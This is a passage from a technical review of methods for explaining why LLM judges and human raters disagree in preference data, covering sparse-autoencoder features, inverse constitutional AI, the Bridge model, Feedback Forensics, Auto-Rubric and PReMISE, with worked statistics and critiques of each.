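On Community Alignment, the feature "presents information in narrative prose, not as an itemized list" has an average coefficient of −0.37. An increase of one standard deviation in this feature therefore multiplies the odds that a rater chooses response A by e^−0.37, or about 0.69, which would lower a 50% chance to about 41%.

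Movva and colleagues also report a more intuitive figure, the difference in predicted win rate between positive and negative values of the feature. For narrative prose, it is −48 points. This is much larger than the nine-point drop above because only 16% of pairs have a nonzero value, which makes the standard deviation small relative to those values. If all the nonzero values were the same size, half positive and half negative, the two groups would be five standard deviations apart. The coefficient would then imply a drop of about 44 points, from 72% to 28%, which is close to the reported figure.

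An average coefficient can also hide raters who disagree with the majority. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment raters prefer prose to lists. When they let only the coefficient for this preference vary by rater, they could predict each rater's other choices slightly better.

The regression finds correlations, and Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure that any feature caused a choice. They control for only one confounder, length, but *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the approach to others that the researcher specifies.

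### Criteria that the data can't reveal

If the two responses in a pair never differ on some quality, z is always zero, so βz is zero and every value of β fits the data equally well. Any method that relies on choices has the same problem. Suppose one rater loves spiritual advice and another hates it, but they otherwise have the same tastes. If no pair contrasts a spiritual answer with a secular one, the two raters will make the same choices, and no such method can tell them apart. For the same reason, a model judge and its raters could differ sharply on spiritual advice without producing any disagreement pairs about it.

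Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that gaps like this are common. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their values varied widely, while 21 language models leaned the same way. When they sampled four answers from a model, at least one reflected traditional values in only 15% of cases and an emphasis on economic and physical security in 30%. Telling a model to write four answers with diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

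Zhang and colleagues used that technique to build Community Alignment, and the features show its effect. PRISM also asked raters to start conversations about values, but it sampled answers independently from 21 models. Its features mostly concern style, tone and whether the model engages with the topic at all, while those in Community Alignment concern content, such as luxury, tradition or environmental sustainability. A researcher can check the features this way before paying anyone to rate the responses.

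But asking for diverse answers can create misleading preferences. On Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability is associated with a win rate 34 points lower, even though 75% of the raters describe themselves as politically center or left. In one pair, a beginner asked for help building a website, and the rejected answer began with a website's environmental impact. Movva and colleagues conclude that raters probably rejected such answers because sustainability was irrelevant to the question. A judge told to penalize answers for emphasizing sustainability would also mark down those where it is relevant.

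### How much of the choices the features explain

Movva and colleagues tested how well all the features together predict the raters' choices. They measured this with AUC, the probability that the predictor gives a higher score to a random pair in which response A won than to one in which response B won. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. They compared the features with the full embeddings and with a reward model, a language model trained on the same choices to score responses.

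| Dataset | Sparse features | Full embeddings | Reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

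On average, the features keep 84% of the embeddings' gain over guessing, even though they reduce 1,536 numbers to about four active ones. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers, most of the loss occurs before this reduction, since even the full embeddings do far worse than the reward model. This may be partly because the embeddings leave out the prompt. Adding terms for how the prompt and response interact raises their AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674.

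These scores are based on the features' numerical values, so they show how much the features predict. A rubric made of the features' names could do worse.

The method also works on model judges, which makes it possible to model the gap between judges and raters. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) applied it to the choices of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 27,734 pairs. They could name 18 of the 32 features, and the features predicted the judges' choices with AUCs of 0.61 to 0.66. Neural networks trained directly on the judges' choices reached AUCs of 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of their 32 features had usable names.

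So the readable features capture less than half of the networks' gain over guessing. Wedgwood and colleagues attribute the gap to nonlinear relationships between the responses and the verdicts. But the networks also had access to the prompts and the sparse autoencoder didn't, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by using readable features.

### Do the features match the reasons people give?

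Some Community Alignment raters explained their choices in writing. Movva and colleagues didn't use these explanations to find the features, so they could check the features against them. For 5,000 pairs, they used GPT-5 to assess whether the rater's explanation mentioned any of the pair's four most active features. GPT-5 found a match in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features.

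This is good evidence that the features describe differences people notice. It is weaker evidence of why raters chose one response over the other, because GPT-5 was told to ignore direction. If a feature was "does not discuss AI" and the rater wrote that they liked the discussion of AI, the two counted as a match. Active features also have an advantage over inactive ones, since they describe what is in the responses and raters usually write about what they read.

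Raters' explanations may also miss what influenced their choice. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 29,347 rated responses from PRISM. Of the features they measured, length had the strongest association with ratings, at 5.6 points on a 100-point scale per standard deviation. Raters also tended to see longer responses as more factual and informative. A rater swayed by length might sincerely write that an answer was more informative, and matching that explanation to the criterion "provides specific information" would seem to confirm the wrong criterion.

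Movva and colleagues also asked three outside machine learning researchers to rate the names of 47 features that predicted choices. By median rating, all 47 were clear and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. Movva and colleagues call this a basic "sniff test", and the ratings don't show whether the names are accurate.

### Opposite preferences about refusals

The strongest preference on LMArena is against refusals, but two safety datasets show the opposite pattern. On HH-RLHF, engaging with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing is associated with a 14-point lower win rate. On PKU-SafeRLHF, fulfilling a harmful request is associated with a 34-point lower win rate. A rubric discovered from LMArena votes could therefore reward behavior that raters in other datasets reject.

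Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so the features don't match exactly across datasets. To compare the same preferences, Movva and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets for 12 chosen features. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. Using a language model for this step fits the argument Peng, Movva and colleagues make in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are most useful for discovering unknown concepts and may be less effective for acting on known ones.

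The relabeling experiment described earlier used the LMArena feature for refusals. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of up to 1,000 pairs with the strongest values for this feature. In these pairs, one response typically refused a toxic request and the other complied. They then trained a small reward model on the relabeled data. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing.

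The experiment confirms that the feature finds labels that make a reward model less safe. It doesn't show whether voters disliked the refusals or wanted the content, since reversing the labels would make the model safer either way. Some evidence suggests they wanted the content. Responses without sexual descriptions had a 14-point lower win rate on LMArena, and the gap didn't change when Movva and colleagues removed every pair with an explicit refusal.

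### Compared with inverse constitutional AI

Movva and colleagues ran both methods on five datasets and took each method's top ten criteria per dataset, or 50 per method. They counted how many significantly predicted the raters' choices, controlling for length and the method's other criteria. The sparse autoencoder produced 43 and inverse constitutional AI produced 28. When they put both methods' criteria into the same regression, the counts fell to 34 and 21.

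The result varies by dataset. On PKU-SafeRLHF, each method had eight significant criteria when tested alone. In the joint regression, all eight from inverse constitutional AI remained significant, but only four from the sparse autoencoder did. The comparison may also favor the sparse autoencoder, because it probably used the precise numerical values of the autoencoder's features, but only a language model's verdict on which response better fits each criterion from inverse constitutional AI.

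The two methods find different kinds of criteria. Inverse constitutional AI tends to produce general ones, such as "directly answers the user's question with specifics". On LMArena it missed the preferences for unsafe responses and for headings, lists and bold text, and on Community Alignment it missed the preference against sustainability. Many criteria from each method remain significant in the joint regression, so Movva and colleagues suggest the methods may complement each other.

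### Correctness, stability and short names

The method probably can't discover that raters prefer correct answers. Two solutions to a math problem can have nearly identical embeddings even if only one is right. Movva and colleagues therefore removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems, and Wedgwood and colleagues did the same. Their results provide little evidence about judges that grade such work.

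It is also unclear how much the features depend on chance. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) notes that sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points often learn different features. Movva and colleagues trained two autoencoders on HH-RLHF, matched each feature with the most similar one in the other, and found the matches were generally close. One pair was "refuses to provide insulting or harmful content" and "refuses to provide harmful, offensive, or policy-violating content". But many HH-RLHF features concern refusals or clarifying questions, so close matches may be easier to find there than in more varied data.

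Even a stable feature can have a name that makes a poor criterion. On HH-RLHF, "explicitly mentions children" is associated with an eight-point higher win rate, but a judge shouldn't reward every mention of children. On Reddit, "provides long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" is associated with a 29-point higher win rate, and "provides detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations" with a 10-point lower one. The features must differ in a way their names don't describe, and a judge given both names couldn't tell them apart. Movva and colleagues recommend treating a name as a starting point and reading pairs with a range of values for the feature.

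## How can the disagreement itself be explained, and not just the raters' preferences?

Inverse constitutional AI and sparse autoencoders can describe the raters' choices or the judge's, but a good description of either doesn't show where the two differ. To study the difference directly, a researcher can look only at the disagreement pairs, describe the judge's and the raters' choices separately and compare the results, or put both sets of choices into one regression with terms that measure the difference.

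### What the disagreement pairs leave out

Suppose each of 1,000 pairs contains one response with bullet points and one in plain text. The judge picks the bulleted response 700 times, the raters pick it 550 times, and they differ on 300 pairs. These figures determine the rest of the table.

| | Judge chose bullets | Judge chose plain text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters chose bullets | 475 | 75 | 550 |
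| Raters chose plain text | 225 | 225 | 450 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

In 225 of the 300 disagreement pairs, the judge chose bullets and the raters chose plain text. A language model that saw only those 300 pairs would probably explain the raters' choices with the criterion "prefer the response without bullet points". But across all 1,000 pairs, the raters chose bullets 55% of the time. A judge that strictly followed this criterion would agree with them on only 450 pairs, compared with 700 for the original judge.

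The disagreement pairs do correctly measure how much more the judge favors bullets than the raters do. The difference between 225 and 75 is 150 pairs, or 15% of the dataset, which equals the gap between the judge's 70% and the raters' 55%. The remedy is therefore to weaken the judge's preference, not reverse it. But measuring how much either party likes bullets also requires the agreement pairs. The same 300 disagreement pairs would appear if the judge chose bullets 900 times and the raters 750 times, or if the judge chose them 400 times and the raters 250.

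Agreement pairs are also a necessary control when the suspected cause is the type of prompt. Suppose requests for creative writing make up 40% of the disagreement pairs and 40% of the agreement pairs. The judge and the raters then disagree about creative writing no more often than about anything else, so its share of the disagreements is not evidence of a weakness in the judge.

### Two regressions, side by side

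Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) use the second design in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. They study answers that cite research papers in response to scientific questions. In their larger dataset, SciArena, 102 researchers made 12,249 comparisons of answers from 23 models. Four open-weight models judged the same pairs in both orders.

For the human choices and for each judge, they fit a separate logistic regression of the form

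logit Pr(A chosen) = β₁x₁ + … + β₅x₅ + u

Each x is the difference between responses A and B on one feature, in standard deviations. The term u stands for adjustments that vary by group, such as the model that wrote the answer or the subject of the question. A regression with such terms is called a mixed-effects model. Without these adjustments, a judge that favored one model's answers for other reasons could appear to favor that model's citation habits.

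Two of the features, citation count and citation diversity, are easy to confuse. Citation count is the number of citations in the answer. Citation diversity measures how evenly those citations are spread over different sources, using the entropy −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of citations that go to source i. An answer with four citations has a diversity of 2 if each cites a different paper and 0 if they all cite the same one.

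The table shows how many percentage points the win rate changes when a feature increases by one standard deviation. An asterisk marks estimates that differ significantly from zero.

| Feature | Raters | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation diversity | +1.8* | +7.5* | +5.2* | +6.2* | +7.0* |
| Citation count | −3.5* | −2.1* | +1.4 | −0.4 | −12.8* |
| Length | −1.2 | +10.1* | +11.1* | +9.4* | 0.0 |
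| Content missing from the other response | +4.2* | +11.3* | +13.5* | +18.0* | +9.2* |

The fifth feature, the age of the cited papers, had no significant effect for the raters or the judges. Raters preferred varied citations but fewer of them. The judges gave variety more weight than the raters did, and three of the four strongly preferred longer answers, while the raters showed no clear preference about length. An analysis of the raters' choices alone would have missed length, even though it is one of the largest differences between the raters and those three judges.

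The second dataset, ResearchQA, reverses that difference. On its 169 comparisons, length raises the win rate by 21.4 points for raters but by only 9.1 for Llama, 11.2 for Gemma and 5.9 for Qwen. Hou and colleagues suggest that the annotators, the data collection and the responses compared may all contribute. One possible reason is that the same two models wrote every pair in ResearchQA. If raters preferred one of those models for other reasons and it tended to write longer answers, that preference would appear in the regression as an effect of length. Either way, a claim that a judge overvalues length is incomplete unless it names the raters and the data.

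Separate regressions can also mislead, because an effect can be significant for the raters and not for the model judge even when the difference between the two is not significant. On ResearchQA, raters penalized extra citations by a significant 6.5 points, while Llama's effect was +0.7 and not significant. If the two estimates are treated as independent, they differ by about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold. The evidence for a difference is stronger for mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list, which raters penalized by 10.1 points and Llama did not penalize, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors.

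### Comparing annotators one trait at a time

*Feedback Forensics* also compares separate descriptions of the judge and the raters. An annotator model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labels which response shows more of each trait. On MultiPref, the toolkit uses the same labels for the human raters and GPT-4-Turbo, so any difference in their kappa-based "strength" scores must come from their choices.

These are the five traits with the largest differences between annotators. The ratios in the last column are calculated from the published strengths.

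| Trait | Average of the four sets of raters | GPT-4-Turbo | Judge divided by raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.34 | 0.38 | 1.1 |
| More structured formatting | 0.24 | 0.29 | 1.2 |
| More formal language | 0.115 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| More concise | −0.29 | −0.32 | 1.1 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.16 | 0.21 | 1.3 |

The judge has the stronger preference every time. Findeis and colleagues suggest that it may follow simpler rules than people do. Random voting by the raters could also produce a gap. If a rater replaces a share ε of their choices with coin flips, the strength of each preference is multiplied by 1 − ε, so noise alone would give the same ratio of judge to rater strength for every trait. A ratio of 1.1 could explain the gaps on verbosity and conciseness, but not much of the gap on formal language and bold text.

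The comparison also depends on whether the annotator model recognizes the traits correctly. To check this, two of the paper's authors labeled ten traits on 101 pairs without seeing the model's labels. When the humans and the model all considered a trait relevant, the model agreed with the humans about which response showed more of it in 88% of cases on average, as often as the two humans agreed with each other. The model did worse on "is more factually correct", where it agreed with the humans only 64% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 90% of the time.

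The ten traits didn't include formal language or bold text, which have the highest ratios in the table. There is some reason to doubt the ratio for formal language. When Findeis and colleagues compared GPT-5.1-Chat with GPT-4o on the related trait "uses more casual language", the strength was 0.03 with Gemini's labels and 0.63 with Claude Haiku 4.5's. Models and people may also understand a familiar word differently. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model judges' ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with response length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings.

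### One model for both

The third design tests the difference itself. In its simplest form, one stacks the raters' and the judge's choices in a single table and adds a variable J, which is 1 for the judge's choices and 0 for the raters'. In the bullet example, the regression is

logit Pr(bullets chosen) = a + dJ

The raters' preference is a = ln(550/450), or 0.20, and the difference between the judge and the raters is d = ln(700/300) − 0.20, or 0.65. The regression uses all 1,000 pairs, so the pairs where they agree serve as the control. It also gives a standard error for d, which has to account for the correlation between the two choices on each pair. With more features, each has one coefficient for the raters' preference and another for the difference.

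Maia Polo and colleagues take a different route in their model, called Bridge. They assume that each pair has a hidden score, Zʰ, for how strongly people prefer response B to response A. The score determines the probabilities of the human verdicts through two cutoffs, α₁ and α₂:

Pr(A wins) = σ(α₁ − Zʰ)

Pr(tie) = σ(α₂ − Zʰ) − σ(α₁ − Zʰ)

Pr(B wins) = 1 − σ(α₂ − Zʰ)

The judge has its own cutoffs and its own score, Zˡ, which depends on the human score and on a list of features x:

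Zˡ = βZʰ + γ₁x₁ + … + γₖxₖ

Here β measures how sharply the judge responds to what people value. Each γ measures how much credit the judge gives a feature beyond what the human score accounts for. A positive γ means the judge values the feature more than raters do, and a negative γ means the judge values it less.

Nobody can observe Zʰ, so Maia Polo and colleagues estimate the model in three steps. First, they find the probability that the judge assigns to each verdict. For GPT models, they read it from the model's output probabilities. For the others, they ask the judge to reason and give a verdict 50 times, and count the results. Second, they find the scores Zˡ and the cutoffs that best reproduce those probabilities. When there are no ties, Zˡ is just the log-odds of choosing B. Third, they rearrange the equation to get

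Zʰ = (Zˡ − γ₁x₁ − … − γₖxₖ) / β

and fit an ordinary ordered logistic regression to the human votes, with the judge's score and the features as inputs. A feature gets a nonzero γ if it helps predict the human vote once the judge's score is known.

For example, suppose ties are impossible, β is 2, and γ for bullets is 0.5. The judge gives a bulleted response an 80% chance of being better than a plain one, which is a score of 1.39. The estimated human score is (1.39 − 0.5)/2, or 0.44, so people would choose the bulleted response about 61% of the time. If the judge instead gave the plain response an 80% chance of being better, the estimated human score in its favor would be (1.39 + 0.5)/2, or 0.94, and people would choose it about 72% of the time. The judge is overconfident in both cases, but more so when it favors bullets.

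In large samples, each estimate of γ is approximately normally distributed, so dividing it by its standard error gives a test of whether the judge and the raters differ on that feature. Maia Polo and colleagues correct for testing many features with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of discoveries that are false.

### What Bridge found

They tested six judges on 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, where people voted between two answers, and on about 2,780 answers from BigGen Bench, which people had scored from 1 to 5. They began with 47 features, from word count to a language model's ratings of creativity. They then merged features that were strongly correlated, because a regression can't reliably separate their effects. The table gives the range of γ across the six judges.

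| Feature | Chatbot Arena | BigGen Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Text length | −0.54 to −2.05 | −0.39 to −0.83 |
| Creativity and engagement | −0.32 to −1.27 | No significant gap |
| Bold text | +0.25 to +0.77 | No significant gap |
| Positive sentiment | No significant gap | −0.12 to −0.31 |

Only the gap on length appears in both datasets. The judges' instructions are one possible cause, since the Chatbot Arena prompt for the three open-weight judges included an instruction to consider whether answers were concise. But the GPT judges show the same gap, and their prompt didn't mention conciseness. When Maia Polo and colleagues split the Chatbot Arena questions by topic, they found no significant gaps on technical ones. But the split left less data for each group, and with a random half of all the Chatbot Arena data, the method detected only 46% of the gaps it found in the full set, before any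 correction for multiple tests.

The most doubtful assumption is that the equation for Zˡ has no error term, which means that a judge's score can depend only on what raters value and the listed features. Other things affect real judges' scores too, and they can make Bridge report a gap where none exists. Suppose the human score is the sum of length and other qualities, and the judge's score is the human score plus random errors that vary as much as the other qualities do. The best prediction of the human score then gives equal weight to the judge's score and to length, because length helps correct for the errors. Bridge would report a γ of about −1 for length, although length affects the judge's score exactly as much as it affects the human score.

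Errors of this kind lower γ for any feature that raters like, and lower it more for less accurate judges. The results for length and creativity fit that pattern, with the largest values for GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, and the smallest for GPT-4.1. This might also help explain why GPT-4-Turbo seems to undervalue length here but not on MultiPref. The result for bold text is harder to explain this way. If Chatbot Arena voters like bold text, as MultiPref raters do, such errors would make γ negative, but it is positive for all six judges.

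The tests of Bridge don't rule this problem out. In one, Maia Polo and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to simulate the human ratings and subtracted a known penalty for bold text, headers or lists from the judge's scores. The estimated γ fell by exactly 1 each time, as it should, but the algebra of the regression guarantees that result for any ratings. In a more realistic test, they told the judge in its prompt to penalize headers. The estimate for headers was −1.0, with a standard error of 0.7, while the estimate for lists was −3.1. Either the judge also penalized lists, or the model didn't separate the two effects well. A third test, with simulated data, added a nonlinear distortion to the judge's scores and still recovered γ well unless the distortion was extreme. But the simulated features were unrelated to what people valued, so the problem with length couldn't arise.

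Bridge can also correct a judge's predictions, and the individual features matter less for that. With 20 to 320 human labels, it improved the predictions even when Maia Polo and colleagues set every γ to zero and adjusted only β and the cutoffs. Adding the features brought smaller gains, and accuracy improved noticeably only on Chatbot Arena. The researcher has to list the features in advance, so Bridge can test a suspected criterion but can't discover one. A sparse autoencoder could supply the features.

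### When readers disagree with one another

The gaps so far are mostly modest, but *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a much larger one. Seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs of short stories. In each pair, one story came from a model trained to reason at length before answering, and the other from a model without that training. The judge was an ensemble of language models that scored each story from 1 to 5 on qualities such as empathy and authenticity, and the story with the higher average won.

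| Comparison | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | Judge's choices for the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic effort) vs. GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) vs. GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 vs. DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95% |
| All pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% |

The judge favored the reasoning models in almost every pair, but its scores for them were only 0.41 points higher on average. A small but consistent lead can win almost every pair, so the win rate makes the judge's preference look stronger than it is. The readers agreed with each other on the better story only 51.9% of the time, barely more than chance, so they may have shared the judge's preference but voted almost at random.

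That explanation would require about 89% of the readers' votes to be coin flips, and the individual results make that unlikely. One reader chose the reasoning model in 48 of the 60 pairs and another in only 22. Random voting around a shared preference would hardly ever produce such a spread, so at least some readers had stable and different tastes. The study also cites three pairs on which all seven readers agreed, but this is weaker evidence, since coin flips would produce about one such pair in 60.

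The study fitted a regression for each reader to find which qualities best predicted their overall choice. Some readers relied mostly on engagement and authenticity, while others weighed several qualities more evenly. With seven readers and 60 pairs each, these profiles are only exploratory, but *JudgeProfile* (2026) finds something similar. Its seven human raters agreed on the winner 57.6% of the time in 21 cases that divided them, but agreed on individual attributes of the responses 92.8% of the time. Model judges show the same pattern, with exceptions. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed about harmfulness 91.5% of the time but about whether the final answer was correct only 66.0% of the time.

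If a judge and a rater both find the same story more engaging but care about engagement to different degrees, a rubric writer can bring them together by changing the weight of that criterion. Changing the weight won't resolve a disagreement about which answer is correct.

The cause of the story judge's preference is still unclear. It gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, and GPT-5 writes much shorter sentences than GPT-4o. But readers also tended to prefer the story with shorter sentences, so sentence length could explain the gap between them only if the judge gave it more weight. It also can't explain why the judge chose R1 in 19 of 20 DeepSeek pairs, since the two DeepSeek models write sentences of similar length.

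### Separating a real difference from noise

Even when raters broadly share the same standards, a single rater will sometimes choose differently from the rest. Suppose a stable majority view would form on each pair if enough people judged it. A single rater disagrees with that majority 20% of the time and the judge disagrees with it 15% of the time, independently. In 1,000 pairs, only the rater disagrees with the majority in 170, and only the judge does in 120. Both disagree with it in another 30, so they agree with each other on those pairs. The rater and judge therefore differ on 290 pairs, or 29%, and the rater is the one who disagrees with the majority in 59% of those.

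A researcher who searched these 290 pairs for the judge's faults would mostly find cases where the judge agreed with the majority. If the rater departed from the majority only through inattention, no criterion explains those departures, but a language model asked for an explanation will still produce one.

Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) examines 2,351 pairs, each with one user's vote and a clear verdict from each of three judges. All three judges contradicted the user on 15.8% of pairs, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements with the user were independent. Such a gap can arise without a shared bias, because one unusual vote can put all three judges on the other side. In the example above, three judges that each depart from the majority independently would all contradict the rater on 12.6% of pairs, while multiplying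 their separate disagreement rates would predict only 2.4%. The study therefore doesn't treat its result as evidence of a shared bias.

More raters per pair do help. The next table continues the example but replaces the single rater with the majority vote of a panel. Each panel member disagrees with the settled view 20% of the time.

| Human reference | Judge differs from it | Share of those differences where the human reference departed |
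|---|---|---|
| One rater | 29% | 59% |
| Majority of three | 22% | 40% |
| Majority of five | 19% | 26% |

These figures assume that raters make mistakes independently and equally often on every pair. Real disagreements cluster on difficult items, where there may be no settled view. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* addresses this with three human annotators. Two determine whether a text is clear or ambiguous, and the model is compared with the third, with each annotator taking a turn as the third. If a judge often contradicts the third annotator on clear texts, the disagreement is probably not due to chance. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, so rater noise is unlikely to explain much of their disagreement with two model judges.

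A panel still can't distinguish a slip from a personal taste, because either one puts a rater in the minority. To tell them apart, the same rater has to judge the same pair again, ideally after enough time to forget the first choice. No reader in the story study judged a pair twice. Repeated choices can also differ without carelessness, since raters sometimes change their criteria as they work.

Some departures from the majority are clearly personal. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gave language models examples of one rater's past choices and asked them to predict that rater's other choices, repeating this for 32 trained raters. Adding the raters' own explanations worked best, and accuracy improved by up to 9.9 percentage points over a judge that had no information about the rater. Personal examples would help little if raters differed only through random mistakes. But some of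 what the examples captured may have been how readily a rater answered "neutral", a habit that carried over across tasks.

Researchers need repeated trials from the judge too. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges gave the same verdict across repeated trials about 86% of the time when sampling with some randomness. Averaging many trials removes this instability but not a preference for whichever response comes first, so researchers must also swap the order between trials. With all these repetitions, a researcher can estimate the sources of disagreement together. *BayesJudge* (2026), for example, models the ambiguity of each item, each rater's pattern of errors and the judge's position bias.

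### Whose bias is it?

If a gap between the judge and the raters remains after enough repeated ratings, it is systematic, but the bias may still be the raters'. Averaging over more people removes individual errors, not shared biases. On MultiPref, GPT-4-Turbo's preference for verbose responses has a strength of 0.38, compared with about 0.37 for non-expert raters and 0.31 for experts. If the experts are right to care less about verbosity, the judge and the non-experts have nearly the same bias, so comparing them would reveal almost none of it.

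In the citation study, some disagreements may be the judges' fault and others the raters'. Raters penalized answers whose citations didn't match the reference list, and the judges mostly didn't, which is plausibly a fault in the judges. The raters' dislike of extra citations is harder to defend. Hou and colleagues warn that even experts can assess citations lazily, and a long row of references may put readers off whether or not the references are good. A judge that ignored the number of citations might disagree with the raters and still be right. Finding out would require checking whether the cited papers support the claims.

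## How do the discovery methods compare on the same data?

Researchers have mostly tested each discovery method on their own choice of data and judge, so we can't rank the methods by the accuracy figures in the previous sections. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) tests six sources of rubrics on the same four datasets: inverse constitutional AI, Auto-Rubric, AutoRule, CritiQ, AgentEval and the paper's own method, PReMISE.

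### Auto-Rubric: revise each criterion, then choose a varied set

Auto-Rubric, the method in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025), checks each criterion on the pair it came from. For the hot dog pair, a language model given the rater's choice of the plain yes might write "Prefer the response that shows more thought about the question". A judge then uses this criterion to choose a response without seeing the rater's choice. If it picks the hedge, the model revises the criterion, perhaps to "Prefer the response that commits to an answer", and the judge chooses again. The model can revise the criterion up to ten times per pair.

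On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, the first drafts recovered 86.1% of the choices and the final versions 95.8%. These figures are high partly because the model is given the right answer and several attempts. A criterion that fits only its own pair, like the earlier one about hot sauce, can still pass the check. Inverse constitutional AI filters more strictly because it also tests each criterion on the other pairs.

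To combine criteria from different pairs, Xie and colleagues look for a set whose members differ in meaning. They turn each of the n criteria into an embedding, make the embeddings the columns of a matrix E, and compute the set's coding rate:

C = ½ ln det(I + EᵀE / (ε²n))

Here I is the identity matrix and ε is a constant, set to 0.5 in the experiments. The coding rate rises as the embeddings point in more varied directions. If every embedding has length 1, a single criterion has a coding rate of 0.80. Adding a criterion with an unrelated meaning raises the rate to 1.10, while adding an exact duplicate leaves it at 0.80. Adding a duplicate of one of the two unrelated criteria to that pair lowers the rate to 1.07. The algorithm keeps adding whichever criterion raises the rate most, until the gain is too small.

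The algorithm works through the data in batches of ten pairs. On HelpSteer3, the gain fell below zero at the sixth batch, and the algorithm stopped after the seventh, having used 70 pairs. A language model then grouped the roughly 60 remaining criteria under five headings, such as "Clarity & Structured Presentation".

The early stop is weak evidence for Xie and colleagues' inference that a compact set of principles governs human preferences. The coding rate measures how varied the criteria are and ignores the raters' choices, so it can't show how well the criteria predict those choices. With ε at 0.5 and embeddings of length 1, it also can't exceed 2, and 60 completely unrelated criteria would already reach 1.94. The gains from adding criteria would therefore shrink almost to zero even if raters cared about hundreds of different things.

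The rubrics seem to help judges. Xie and colleagues tested them with six judge models on four benchmarks, which check whether a judge prefers the response labeled as better. On average, the HelpSteer3 rubric raised accuracy by 2.8 points over the same judge without a rubric, and a rubric from inverse constitutional AI raised it by 1.8 points.

With the rubric derived from 70 preference pairs, Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% on RewardBench 2, while Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model trained on 26 million pairs, scored 78.2%. Qwen3-8B already scored 74.4% without a rubric, so the 70 pairs added only 6.5 points. It also reasoned before each verdict and voted ten times per question. A different Skywork model, built on Llama-3.1-8B, scored 86.5%.

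Selecting a varied set of criteria appears to help. When Xie and colleagues selected criteria at random instead, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 3.2 points on RewardBench 2 and 1.3 on another benchmark, RM-Bench. The evidence that checking each criterion helps is more mixed. When the model revised its criteria without learning whether they had worked, accuracy fell by 2.3 points on RM-Bench but by only 0.3 on RewardBench 2, which is within the variation between runs.

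### AutoRule, CritiQ and AgentEval

*AutoRule* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) extracts criteria from a model's chain of thought. Wang and Xiong told DeepSeek-R1 which response was preferred in each of 256 pairs, asked it to justify the preference, and had it turn its reasoning into rules. It then merged the rules, which left 1% to 2% of the original number. They used these rules to train Llama-3-8B, rewarding responses that satisfied more of them. The trained model had a length-adjusted win rate of 21.6% against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 16.8% for the best baseline. The improvement may not be due to the extracted rules, though, because Wang and Xiong also told the model that checked the rules to pass only concise responses, and without that instruction the win rate was 16.5%.

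CritiQ, which Guo and colleagues introduced in 2025, also extracts criteria from human preferences, but they originally designed it to assess data quality. In the comparison by Roy and colleagues, it produced broad criteria such as "coherence", "depth" and "correctness". The number of criteria ranged from ten on Chatbot Arena questions to one, "safety", on HH-RLHF.

AgentEval (Arabzadeh et al., 2024) uses a language model to propose criteria from a description of the task, without using preferences. It then tests the criteria on responses with random sentences deleted and removes criteria that discriminate poorly. On all four datasets it produced the same criteria: helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and relevance. AgentEval is a useful control because it shows how well a judge does with criteria that anyone could write without looking at the raters' choices.

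### How PReMISE finds and audits rubrics

PReMISE first has a model list 5 to 15 criteria on which the two responses in a pair differ. It then repeatedly groups similar criteria and merges them, but only if no response could score high on one and low on the other. A criterion about factual accuracy in biology therefore stays separate from one about factual accuracy in SQL. On UltraFeedback, merging reduced 3,151 criteria to 711, of which 40 each combined at least ten of the originals. PReMISE picks about 20 from this group, favoring criteria that are common and differ from one another.

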